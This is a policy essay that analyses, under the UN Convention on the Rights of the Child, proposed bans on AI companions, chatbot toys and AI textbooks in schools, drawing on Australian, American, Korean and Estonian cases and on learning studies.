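Articles 13 and 17 protect children's access to information. Under article 13, a State may restrict that access only through a clear law, for a purpose the article lists, and only as far as necessary. Human rights bodies understand "necessary" to include proportionality. The restriction must work, no milder restriction can be enough, and the benefit must outweigh what the child loses. It must also suit children's evolving capacities. A government inspired by Australia might consider banning under-16s from using AI companions, or all chatbots.

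The wider ban does better at the first step because it is easier to write clearly. If the ban covered every chatbot, the legislature would not have to distinguish companions from general chatbots, though it would still have to decide whether to include search engines that answer in conversation. A government could justify either ban on the ground of the protection of health.

A ban on companion chatbots is easier to justify as necessary than a ban on all chatbots. The suspected harm comes from children's attachment to a chatbot and from dangerous replies, and companion chatbots are built to encourage attachment. A ban on all chatbots would mostly prevent uses unrelated to these harms. In UNICEF's ten-country surveys, far more children used AI for homework than for advice about worries. A government could require general chatbots to respond safely when children raise worries, and still let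 children use them for homework.

A milder measure than a ban may also be enough for companions. The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, raised this objection to the social media ban in 2024, when it expressed serious reservations about the bill and suggested placing a legal duty of care on the companies instead. The government replied that it intended to legislate for a duty of care as well. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because if a duty of care would have protected children well enough, the ban was unnecessary. Similarly, a State should ban companions only if it has good reason to think that children would still come to serious harm after companies had removed manipulative messages and limited the companions' memory. An experiment comparing redesigned companions with no companion would help to settle this.

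The best argument for the Australian law is that a family that keeps a thirteen-year-old off Instagram on its own may cut her off from her friends, while a common rule spares every family that choice. The evaluation partly supports this. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, and one child aged 10 to 12 wrote that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". The argument is much weaker for AI companions, because a child without one can still talk to classmates who have them.

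If seven in ten children kept their AI companions despite a ban, as they kept their social media accounts, the ban would protect at most the other three, and the seven might hide their use. When the Australian law took effect, UNICEF warned that social media can be a lifeline for isolated children and that bans could backfire by sending children to less regulated services. There is only slight evidence of such a shift in Australia so far. Use of the streaming site Kick rose from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent, but that is roughly from two children in the sample to nine, and Kick is itself restricted. Use of Pinterest, which the restrictions don't cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent, but the evaluators can't tell whether the law caused this.

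The government defended the age limit after the evaluation by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is fair in that a law can be worthwhile even if many teenagers break it. But unlike alcohol, information is something children have a right to under the Convention. Anika Wells, the communications minister, has also spoken of an Australian child's right "to be free from harm". The Convention protects children from harm too, and a State has to respect that right as well as the right to information.

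A ban on all chatbots would therefore fail the test. It would take away help with homework and a tool that some pupils use to translate or simplify difficult texts. A ban on companion chatbots could pass the test for younger children. For fifteen-year-olds, it is hard to justify until a State has tried design rules, because it gives no weight to what they can manage that a nine-year-old can't.

In March 2026 the minister tied Australia's definition of a restricted social media platform more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful design features. The regulator's list of platforms stayed the same, but in principle a platform could now avoid the age limit by removing those features. A similar approach would improve a law on companions. Banning only companions with specified manipulative features would give companies a reason to build safer ones that children could use.

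### How three sets of adults asked children

An age limit affects children directly, so article 12 entitles them to be heard. The Australian government introduced its bill on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee took submissions for about a day, received some 15,000, held one hearing and reported on 26 November. Parliament passed the bill within days. A longer parliamentary inquiry into social media had just ended without recommending a ban. An organisation with a policy team can write a submission in a day, but a teacher would struggle to explain a bill to a class of twelve-year-olds and collect their opinions in that time. By comparison, the industry associations that drafted the codes on age-restricted material allowed a month for public comment, according to the eSafety Commissioner.

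After Parliament had decided on the ban and the age, the regulator consulted more than 345 people from over 160 organisations, including children, but only about how to implement the law. In both surveys for the official evaluation, about two thirds of parents said they supported the law. Children were not asked whether they supported it, though they will be in later surveys. Children in the second survey thought the right age for an account was 13.6 on average, compared with about 15 among parents.

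In April 2026 the European Commission asked almost 5,000 children from all EU member states about a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. *Commission survey shows children want better rules to ensure digital fairness* (2026) reports that 72 per cent favoured some form of age verification on social media, and 48 per cent called for rules on addictive design. These figures count against the assumption that children prefer safer design to age checks. However, a child may favour age checks because they keep adult strangers away from her, and still oppose being banned herself. The children answered through the EU's participation platform, so they were probably more engaged than most children.

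The Commission asked children for their views before it made its proposal, which is a clear improvement on Australia's procedure. But a survey shows only what children think of the options adults give them. Few children can judge a rule on chatbot memory without first learning what a chatbot stores.

Children's Parliament, a Scottish charity, ran a project on AI with the Scottish AI Alliance and the Alan Turing Institute. In workshops, children aged 7 to 11 learned about AI, discussed how it affected their rights and developed messages for adults. This method suits young children, who can discuss whether a machine has treated someone fairly long before they can comment on a bill. The groups were too small to represent Scottish children in general. The project also wasn't part of developing a particular law, so no minister had to explain rejecting a proposal.

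A government considering a ban on AI companions could hold workshops to learn what children value and fear, then survey a random sample to measure how common those opinions are. It should include children who use companions, children who have stopped, and children it might otherwise overlook, such as those in care or with disabilities. It should do this before choosing the age limit.

### What "due weight" requires

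In its general comment No. 12 (2009), on the right to be heard, the Committee says that adults must not only listen to children but also take their views seriously and tell them how those views influenced the outcome. Age alone doesn't determine how much a child's view should count, because children's understanding also depends on their experience and the information they have. But a government may still adopt a ban that most children oppose, because article 12 doesn't give them a veto.

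A government that decides against children's views should answer their reasons. Before the Australian law took effect, 43.8 per cent of the children in the evaluation expected it to affect them badly. One had a job and used Snapchat to swap shifts with colleagues. Giving that child's view due weight might mean exempting such messaging from the law, or making sure the child has another way to swap shifts. If a minister rejects the exemption because strangers also use Snapchat to reach children, the minister should explain this in words a fourteen-year-old can understand. Three months after the law took effect, only 19.9 per cent of the children reported a negative effect, but many had kept their accounts, so the lower figure doesn't show that the earlier worries were mistaken.

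The same applies when children favour a ban. Their support is evidence that the problem is real and that the rule may be easier to enforce, and a government shouldn't dismiss it as a view picked up from their parents. But a majority of children cannot give up the rights of the minority. If 72 per cent of thirteen-year-olds wanted to ban AI companions, the State would still have to show that the ban had to cover a boy with a stammer who used one to practise conversation. It would need to ask him whether a companion without the manipulative features would meet his needs.

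## Toys with chatbots: how much evidence a regulator needs for the youngest children

A government deciding whether shops may sell toys with chatbots has even less evidence than it has on teenagers and AI companions. Few very young children can give a useful opinion on a proposed law, and nobody has yet followed a child who grew up with a toy that holds conversations. In paragraph 15 of general comment No. 25, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that devices should not replace in-person contact. It also asks States to pay specific attention to the earliest years, "when brain plasticity is maximal" and close relationships shape how a child thinks and feels. In those years, it says, "precautions may be required", depending on a technology's design, purpose and uses.

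Precaution means restricting a product before anyone has shown that it causes harm. Paragraph 22 allows for this at any age, and paragraph 15 gives a reason to act sooner for young children. The Committee's general comment No. 7 (2005) treats early childhood as the years before a child turns eight. The 'may be required' wording does not instruct States to ban anything. A State also has to consider a toy's design, so a bear that reads stories aloud need not be treated the same as one that tells a child it is her best friend.

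### How the toys work, and why they get worse in long conversations

A chatbot toy records the child's speech and sends the recording over the internet. One program turns the speech into text, a large language model writes a reply, and another program speaks the reply through the toy. The toy maker usually rents the model from a company such as OpenAI and adds hidden instructions, for example that the user is five years old. Several companies may store what the child said.

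Older talking toys were easier to check. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its answers from thousands of prewritten lines, so an inspector could have read everything the doll might say. Nobody can do that with a language model, which composes a new answer each time.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After half an hour, the instructions for talking to a five-year-old are a small part of a long text, and each question may go only slightly further than the last one the model answered. A short memory reduces this problem. The Miko 3, a small robot for ages 5 to 10, kept almost nothing from one question to the next when testers tried it in 2025. This made it less engaging, but also harder to lead gradually into unsuitable topics.

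### What adult testers found

Those testers were Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. They bought four toys and fully tested three, because the fourth could not stay online. They asked about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of between ten minutes and an hour. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Four toys have results from both years:

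| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear | Said where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sex in detail | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 | Said where to find matches, and sometimes protested when the tester wanted to leave | Protested less often |
| Grok, Curio's stuffed rocket | Refused most dangerous questions | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
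| Alilo's plastic bunny, for ages 3 and up | Gave sexually explicit answers | Did so again, and said where to find bleach and knives |

Kumma performed worst of the three toys in the main 2025 test. In brief exchanges it usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. In longer ones it discussed a sexual topic that the researcher had mentioned and introduced new ones. The researchers accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions.

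FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after the report came out. OpenAI cut off the company's access for breaking its rules (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). According to Combs (2025), FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit. None of this was a recall, which would also cover the bears families already own. American toy recalls are nearly always voluntary, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot automatically order one.

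PIRG's tests show that a toy can fail, but not how often it fails with real children, because adults chose the questions and the toys' answers varied from one conversation to the next. Still, the tests are enough evidence to stop the sale of a particular toy, because a toy that tells a three-year-old where the bleach is should not be on sale, however rarely it does so. Regulators already treat lead this way. American law limits lead in the paint on toys to 90 parts per million, and an inspector who finds more doesn't also have to show that a child got sick.

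### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study of how small children get on with a toy that behaves roughly as its maker intended. Over a year, the researchers surveyed early-years staff and held focus groups and workshops, some of them with 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, and then interviewed each child and a parent while the child drew. Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* reports that the children were between three and five and that Gabbo's chatbot came from OpenAI.

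The chatbot toy Gabbo responded poorly to young children's pretend play and feelings. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When another three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard and answered that it was a happy little bot. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". That reply sounds like it came from a safety filter. If so, the stricter filters that PIRG's results support could make toys worse at comforting children, and a regulator would have to test for both weak filters and poor responses to children's feelings.

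Some children hugged and kissed Gabbo, but children also hug teddy bears that can't speak. The researcher Emily Goodacre cautions that such reactions may reflect a vivid imagination. Her main worry is that a child may tell the toy about a feeling instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either. The warning in paragraph 15 is about this substitution. The study cannot show whether it happens at home, because the children were meeting the toy for the first time and there was no comparison group. The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch each child closely.

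### Two moratoriums, an investigation and a retailer's ban

California and New York have decided not to wait for better evidence. The Californian law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031 the manufacture and sale of toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Padilla, who wrote the bill, presents the four years as time to get the protections right.

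New York's ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under. Governor Hochul signed it on 24 November, and companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The ban starts on 22 February 2027 and lasts five years. Under the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general does not have to prove that a toy injured anyone.

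Neither law provides for research to help legislators decide whether to renew the ban, so they may know little more in 2031 than they do now. The New York State Senate's original bill would have required four state officials to report within four years on the toys' educational value, on emotional attachment, on whether the toys replace human contact, and on how their effects differ by stage of development. The amended text omits this requirement, although in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, the sponsor still described the pause as time for experts to study the toys.

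The Californian definition also has a gap. To count as a companion chatbot, a product must be able to meet a user's social needs, "including by" sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The maker of a toy that forgets each conversation could argue that the toy does not qualify. This would encourage makers to give toys shorter memories, which is not bad in itself, but such a toy could still answer "I'm sad" with a cheerful change of subject.

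The United Kingdom is bound by the Convention but has done less than these two American states, which are not. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that at least 28 chatbot toys are on sale there with no evidence of safety testing. The government is investigating one of them, a plush bunny for children aged three and up that gave sexual answers to a child's innocent questions. On 20 November, 52 MPs and peers asked ministers to use their existing powers to stop sales until the toys are proven safe, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026).

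The EU adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation in November 2025. Before selling a digital toy, manufacturers will have to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers. This puts the burden on the company before sale without banning the product. However, the main duties apply only from August 2030, when a baby born on the day of adoption will be nearly five.

Amazon moved faster than any of these governments. The campaign group Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that by 3 December 2026 Amazon had removed chatbot toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo and at least five other brands. EBay had not done the same. Brands now need Amazon's approval before they can sell such toys on its site. This also places a burden of proof on them before sale, but Fairplay complains that it is unclear how Amazon will decide. A retailer can also reverse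 its policy at any time, and it owes children no explanation.

### Why a regulator might act before harm is shown

One argument for restricting the toys now is that their effects could be permanent. A child who learns before starting school that a friend is always available and never wants a turn may find later friendships harder. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a young brain's plasticity may also help it recover, so irreversible harm is only a possibility, though one that gives reason for caution.

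A stronger argument is that research may take too long to help the children it studies. A study that recruits three-year-olds in 2027, follows them until they start school and takes a year to report will come out around 2030. By then its subjects will be six, and three more year groups will have passed the age of three while the toys were on sale. With a product for teenagers, a regulator can at least hope to correct a mistake while the same users are still young enough to benefit.

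Small children also cannot consent to the risk or describe it afterwards. A parent consents for them, but the toy is most reliable early in a conversation, so a parent who tries it for five minutes may miss problems that could appear when the child talks to it alone for an hour.

Finally, a four-year-old loses little from a ban, because she can still ask adults questions and play with other toys. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". That is a slogan, but it fits the right to play in article 31 of the Convention, because a toy that leads the conversation leaves less for the child to invent. A temporary ban on toys with chatbots for under-eights is therefore much easier to justify under article 13 than Australia's age limit for social media.

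The same reasoning does not support California's limit of 16. Paragraph 15 also mentions adolescence, but only when it recommends advice for parents and teachers. A law that stops a fifteen-year-old from buying a robot with a chatbot in it gives her almost no protection if she is allowed to use ChatGPT on her phone. New York's limit of 12 is closer to the Committee's reasoning, though still well above the early years.

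### What a ban could cost

A temporary ban is reasonable if the State uses the time to find out more, which is why the missing studies in California and New York matter so much. A permanent ban is more open to the objection that the evidence is weak. If 14 children and a handful of adult testers are enough to ban a product, a government could have banned audiobooks and television on similar grounds.

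Critics can also point out that some toys improved without a ban, as Kumma did within a year, after bad publicity and the loss of its supplier. But Alilo also promised a review after the 2025 tests, and its bunny failed again. A compulsory test before sale would have kept the bunny out of the shops and let a repaired Kumma back in, but it would not have shown whether either toy reduces the time a child spends talking to people.

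The most serious objection is that some children may lose something useful. Murray and colleagues themselves cite a study in which a chatbot used in school classes improved primary pupils' results in English as a foreign language. But they note that researchers want systems built for particular educational goals, unlike the general chatbots in today's toys. Most parents and educators in the Cambridge study also thought the toys could help children communicate.

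A four-year-old with delayed speech who sees a therapist once a week might benefit from practising every day with a chatbot toy. Article 23 of the Convention requires States to help disabled children achieve the fullest possible individual development, so a government can't ignore this possibility. Today's toys may work badly for her, since Gabbo misheard children with no known speech problem. A device that a clinic supplies for therapy may also fall outside a ban on toys, but it would be safer to expressly exempt products that a therapist supervises and a trial has shown to work.

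### A trial that could settle it, and who should pay

A State could require companies to prove, before selling a toy, that it does not give out dangerous information or sexual content. As with other chatbots, no laboratory can test a toy's effects on children's development in advance, so the State itself has to arrange for that evidence to be gathered.

It would be better to run the trial with families who already own a chatbot toy, because giving the toys to families who don't want them would be hard to defend. The trial would recruit 1,000 families with children aged three or four. Their toys would need to have passed the laboratory test and to let parents switch off the chatbot, as the Miko 3 does. The researchers would ask a random half of the families to switch off the chatbot for a year and keep using the toy's stories and games.

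Paragraph 15 suggests the main measure, how much the child talks with other people. Small recorders worn on a few days each month could count these exchanges without storing the words. Assessors who don't know which group a child is in would test vocabulary and watch the child play with others. If a fifth of the families dropped out, leaving 400 in each group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A study of 14 children, split into two groups of seven, could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

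The State should decide in advance how it will respond to each result. If children with the chatbot talked less with people, the ban should continue for that age group. If they talked as much and their language improved, the toys could return under a licence while the researchers followed the children until they were seven or eight. If there was no clear difference, the case for banning the toys would be much weaker, and a content test with a warning label might be enough. A separate trial should compare the toys with ordinary practice for children who have delayed speech or are learning a second language, because an average result could hide a benefit for them.

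Such a trial would have to be run where the toys are still legal, or under an exemption. New York's law forbids anyone to "distribute" a chatbot toy and makes no exception for research, so a university there could hesitate even to lend replacements to families whose toys broke.

Charities paid for the Cambridge study. The companies that want to sell the toys and the developers who supply the models should pay for the next one, but they should not choose the researchers or be able to withhold the results. In paragraph 30 of general comment No. 25, the Committee makes States responsible for ensuring that research on children's digital lives is adequately funded and available to the public. A government could pay for the trial up front and recover the money through a licence fee. At $3,000 per family, a trial with 1,000 families would cost $3 million, or $10 on each of 300,000 toys. If the toys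 failed and never returned to the shops, taxpayers would bear the loss, but it would be a modest price for evidence that other countries could also use.

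## AI in schools: South Korea, Estonia and the evidence on learning

Pupils can't refuse a mathematics textbook their government has chosen, whereas a family can choose not to buy an AI toy. When a State buys AI for its schools, its own conduct is at issue as well as the supplier's. It must respect pupils' rights when it uses the software, and it must fulfil their right to education with or without AI. Parents' consent is a weak justification because a family that objects may have no other school available.

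### What a ministry has to show

Article 28 of the Convention recognises the right to education "on the basis of equal opportunity". It requires States to make secondary as well as primary education accessible to every child, and to encourage international cooperation that spreads modern teaching methods, taking particular account of developing countries. Under Article 29, education should aim to develop each child's abilities and respect for the child's own language and culture. Neither article gives children a right to an AI tutor or prohibits the use of one.

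In paragraphs 101 to 105 of general comment No. 25, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that states should invest equitably in computers, broadband, electricity and teacher training. They should also ensure that technology does not undermine in-person education and "is justified for educational purposes". Schools should buy technology under evidence-based standards that protect children from discrimination, commercial exploitation and misuse of their data. As an example of a violation, the Committee cites software that records what a child does and shows it to parents without the child's knowledge or consent.

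The word "educational" excludes some popular reasons for buying AI. When Estonia announced its programme, President Alar Karis hoped that it would strengthen the economy and help the country become "the world's smartest nation", according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. These hopes are legitimate, but a ministry still has to show what pupils themselves would gain.

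Under paragraphs 104 and 105, schools should also teach digital literacy from preschool onwards, including how companies use automated processing and persuasion. This doesn't require giving every child a chatbot, since seven-year-olds can learn that a chatbot makes mistakes by watching their teacher find an error in its answer.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

President Yoon Suk Yeol's government made AI textbooks its flagship education reform. It wanted software that would adjust exercises to each pupil and give instant feedback. In January 2023 it amended regulations to include AI software in the legal definition of "textbook", and it set aside 533.3 billion won (roughly $400 million) for development, training and infrastructure, according to a timeline by the local news outlet Breeze in Busan. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) gives a separate figure of $760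 million over three years for training teachers in digital technology. Publishers invested about 800 billion won, according to Financial News (2025).

The first textbooks covered mathematics, English and computing, for the third and fourth years of primary school and the first year of both middle and high school. After criticism, the ministry dropped its plans for Korean and home economics and postponed social studies and science until 2027.

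On 26 December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed a bill to downgrade AI textbooks to optional "educational materials" (The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed*). The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed it. About 50 days before the start of term, schools still didn't know what the software would cost or whether they had to use it, and regional education offices were giving them conflicting instructions (The Asia Business Daily's *50 Days Until School Starts... AI Textbooks 'Lost Their Way'*). The government then made adoption voluntary, and the textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025.

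Teachers and parents complained that schools weren't ready, that training was inadequate and that nobody had shown the textbooks worked. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* reports that some pupils liked the instant feedback in class, while others struggled to concentrate.

On 4 August 2025, after one semester, the National Assembly voted again to remove the software's textbook status, and this time the change became law. The new definition of a textbook covers printed books and e-books but excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). Principals may still choose the software, but it has lost its legal basis for public funding. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* forecast that subscription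 fees would double to around 100,000 won and adoption would fall to 2 or 3 per cent.

The vote did not show that the textbooks taught badly, and one semester in schools that had volunteered couldn't have shown whether they did. The government had already failed to meet paragraph 103 when it rewrote the definition of a textbook and committed the money more than a year before the pilot, which Breeze in Busan dates to spring 2024. Because the textbooks were due to arrive in stages anyway, the ministry could easily have tested them by drawing lots to decide which schools got them first and comparing the pupils' results a year later.

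The opposition People Power Party called the change a setback for classroom innovation (The Korea Times, 2025). *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters* (Yoo, 2025) reports that other critics said the change wasted large investments and damaged the country's ambitions in AI. Neither money already spent nor a national AI strategy is an educational purpose. The Asia Business Daily reports a better objection, that only children in private education would now get AI materials. If the textbooks worked, the vote took them away from the families least able to replace them, but parliament couldn't know whether they worked without the comparison between schools.

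### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme was also national, but it trained teachers first and made participation voluntary. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a favourable case study on a website for public servants, gives the fullest account. By various estimates, between 64 and 90 per cent of students already used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, so the government thought a ban unrealistic. From August 2025 it gave every upper secondary teacher free access to the premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Teachers also meet in study circles once or twice a month to work out new methods, according to Euronews (2026).

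Students were due to start on 1 September 2025, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025). But schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons, and the rules on minors' data were also an obstacle. Estonia rightly waited until parliament changed the law in December, and students got their application in late January 2026.

The application runs on OpenAI's technology, and researchers at the University of Tartu helped to design it. A student who requests an essay about Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The developers test the application against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to find their own mistakes. Its replies are in Estonian except in language lessons, which fits article 29's provision on the child's own language. Nobody may use the conversations to train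 the underlying model.

The pilot year covered 154 schools and about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. It cost €4 million including teacher training, or about €200 per student, and private partners paid half. In paragraph 29 of general comment No. 25, the Committee warns States not to let business contributions interfere with their own mandate. Estonia could heed this warning by keeping the right to change suppliers and publishing the contract.

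By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the application each week. These weekly users made up fewer than one in five of the students in the pilot. Most of the others presumably went on using commercial chatbots, which write an essay as soon as a student asks for one.

The programme did ask students for their opinions, holding discussions with 950 of them in 18 schools between March and May 2026. Students most often said that AI can't replace teachers and classmates (Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026)). Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), by a participant in the programme's student scheme, draws on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools and describes a wide gap between the schools. At some, people didn't even know how to create an account, so giving every school a free licence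 didn't produce equal access.

AI Leap commissioned an outside risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which began work on 22 January 2026, days before the students got access, and finished on 30 June. The experts identified twelve risks, including too little support for students' holistic development, a weaker relationship between teacher and student, withdrawal from human company, and price rises by the supplier. A child rights impact assessment should have shaped the pilot. This assessment came too late for that, but in time for the next stage.

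In September 2026 the programme expanded to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach younger pupils. In basic schools it concentrates on teachers, and pupils don't get the application yet (Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026)). Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. That caution respects children's evolving capacities. But Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, acknowledges that basic-school pupils already use AI on a massive scale, so for now they use versions not designed for teaching.

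Nobody yet knows whether Estonian students learn more with the application. Estonia came first in Europe in mathematics and science in the September 2026 results of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, but the pupils took the test in 2025, before students had the application (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, *PISA 2025*, 2026). A randomised trial should give a better answer, with first findings due in late 2026. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a measurement system that the company developed for such research with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. The product's supplier and designers hold the conversation logs, so it is convenient to have them help evaluate it, but their involvement makes it important to publish the analysis plan in advance and let other researchers check the data.

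### High marks in practice, low marks in the exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes the best-known experiment on this question. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school were divided into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had no AI. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat program running on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. All the students then took an exam without AI.

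| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Loss largely avoided |

If the students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50. The practice results alone would have made GPT Base look helpful. GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented the drop in exam marks, but the large improvement in practice with GPT Tutor didn't carry over into the exam.

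Students with GPT Base often copied its answers, including wrong ones. They thought they had learned as much as the others (PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*), so asking them would not have revealed the problem either. Under article 12 a ministry should take seriously what students say about using a tool, but it can't treat their satisfaction as evidence that they are learning.

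GPT-4 made mistakes in school mathematics that current models rarely make. Better models remove the harm from copying wrong answers but also make copying more rewarding, so it is unclear from the GPT-4 results whether the effect on learning would now be larger or smaller.

### What later studies found

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that the problem has persisted since GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an American maths practice program. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, high-school students' time on word problems fell by 31.3 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and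 eleven-year-olds.

The researchers also found that in supervised college placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, which would reduce a success rate of 60 per cent to about 53. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose, as one would expect if students were using AI. The researchers didn't observe who used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another cause that would lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones on the same kind of problem.

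Experiments have produced more favourable results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, combined 14 of them and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past seven or eight of every hundred classmates. In their own trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic for up to 35 minutes, and a randomly chosen half could use AI, including GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Those with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate test without it and 0.21 higher a week later. The result after a week narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the students were adults.

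How students used the chatbot seems to matter more than whether they had one. A week later, students who had asked it to explain things were still ahead, while those who had it write their essay had lost their advantage. Students chose how to use it, so the result may partly reflect existing differences between them. But Contractor and Reyes also identified six experiments that randomly assigned students to different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, steering students towards doing their own thinking raised later scores. They cite a similar pattern among Chinese secondary pupils, where AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest.

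The largest recent school trial took place in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 12 schools over eight weeks. It tested Guided Learning, a version of Gemini that mostly asks questions. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that pupils who used it gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than the control group. Guided Learning gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its messages, and teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions.

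Ghahramani, who works for Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that these pupils normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so the estimate reflects slow progress in their schools as much as the effect of the software. The gain is still substantial. In an earlier Nigerian pilot, pupils who used Microsoft's GPT-4 assistant in an after-school programme for six weeks did better in a pen-and-paper test (World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*). Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations, though the extra lessons may account for some of that.

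There is less evidence that the gains last, which matters because a child's development takes years. The Nigerian pupils took their test after the six-week programme, Ghahramani reports no follow-up after the eight weeks, and the American students took their second test only a week after the first.

### Testing children without the tool

A tool can therefore raise a pupil's performance while reducing how much she learns. Suppose a ministry tries an AI writing assistant. Marks for essays written with it rise from 60 to 75, but in a handwritten test six months later its users average 55, against 58 for pupils who never had it. Teachers' weekly marks would suggest success, and only the later test would show that the assistant was failing the aim of article 29.

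A ministry that wants to meet paragraph 103 should make such a test a condition of the contract. It could choose at random which schools start first, test pupils without AI at the end of the year and again after the summer holidays, and keep the right to cancel if pupils in the schools that started first have fallen behind. It should publish separate results for weaker pupils, since an average could hide a loss among them. It should also record whether pupils talk less with teachers and classmates, because paragraph 101 protects in-person education, which a mathematics test doesn't measure.

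Article 29 is about the child's own abilities, which is a reason to test pupils without AI. One objection is that these children will always have AI. This has some force, because schools stopped drilling pupils in logarithm tables once calculators were cheap, and the usual reply, that people need to catch the machine's mistakes, gets weaker as machines make fewer of them. But a pupil who can't construct an argument without a chatbot depends on a company's product to work out what she thinks, which is a greater loss than forgetting how to use a table. Schools can reasonably test what pupils do with AI as well, as long as they keep testing them without it.

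The tests also need an exception for disability. If a boy with dyslexia normally uses software that reads texts aloud, a history exam without it would measure his dyslexia rather than his knowledge of history. He should keep the reading software in the exam and lose only the program that would answer the questions for him.

### When withholding AI could breach the Convention

Caution about AI can also harm children, and the Committee is most explicit about this for disabled children. It lists bans on digital devices in schools among the barriers they face, and recommends that States ensure access to affordable assistive technology (general comment No. 25, para. 90). A school that bans all AI might take live captions away from a deaf girl. The State would have great difficulty defending that under articles 2 and 23 of the Convention, because the ban would deny her access to the lesson but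 only inconvenience her hearing classmates.

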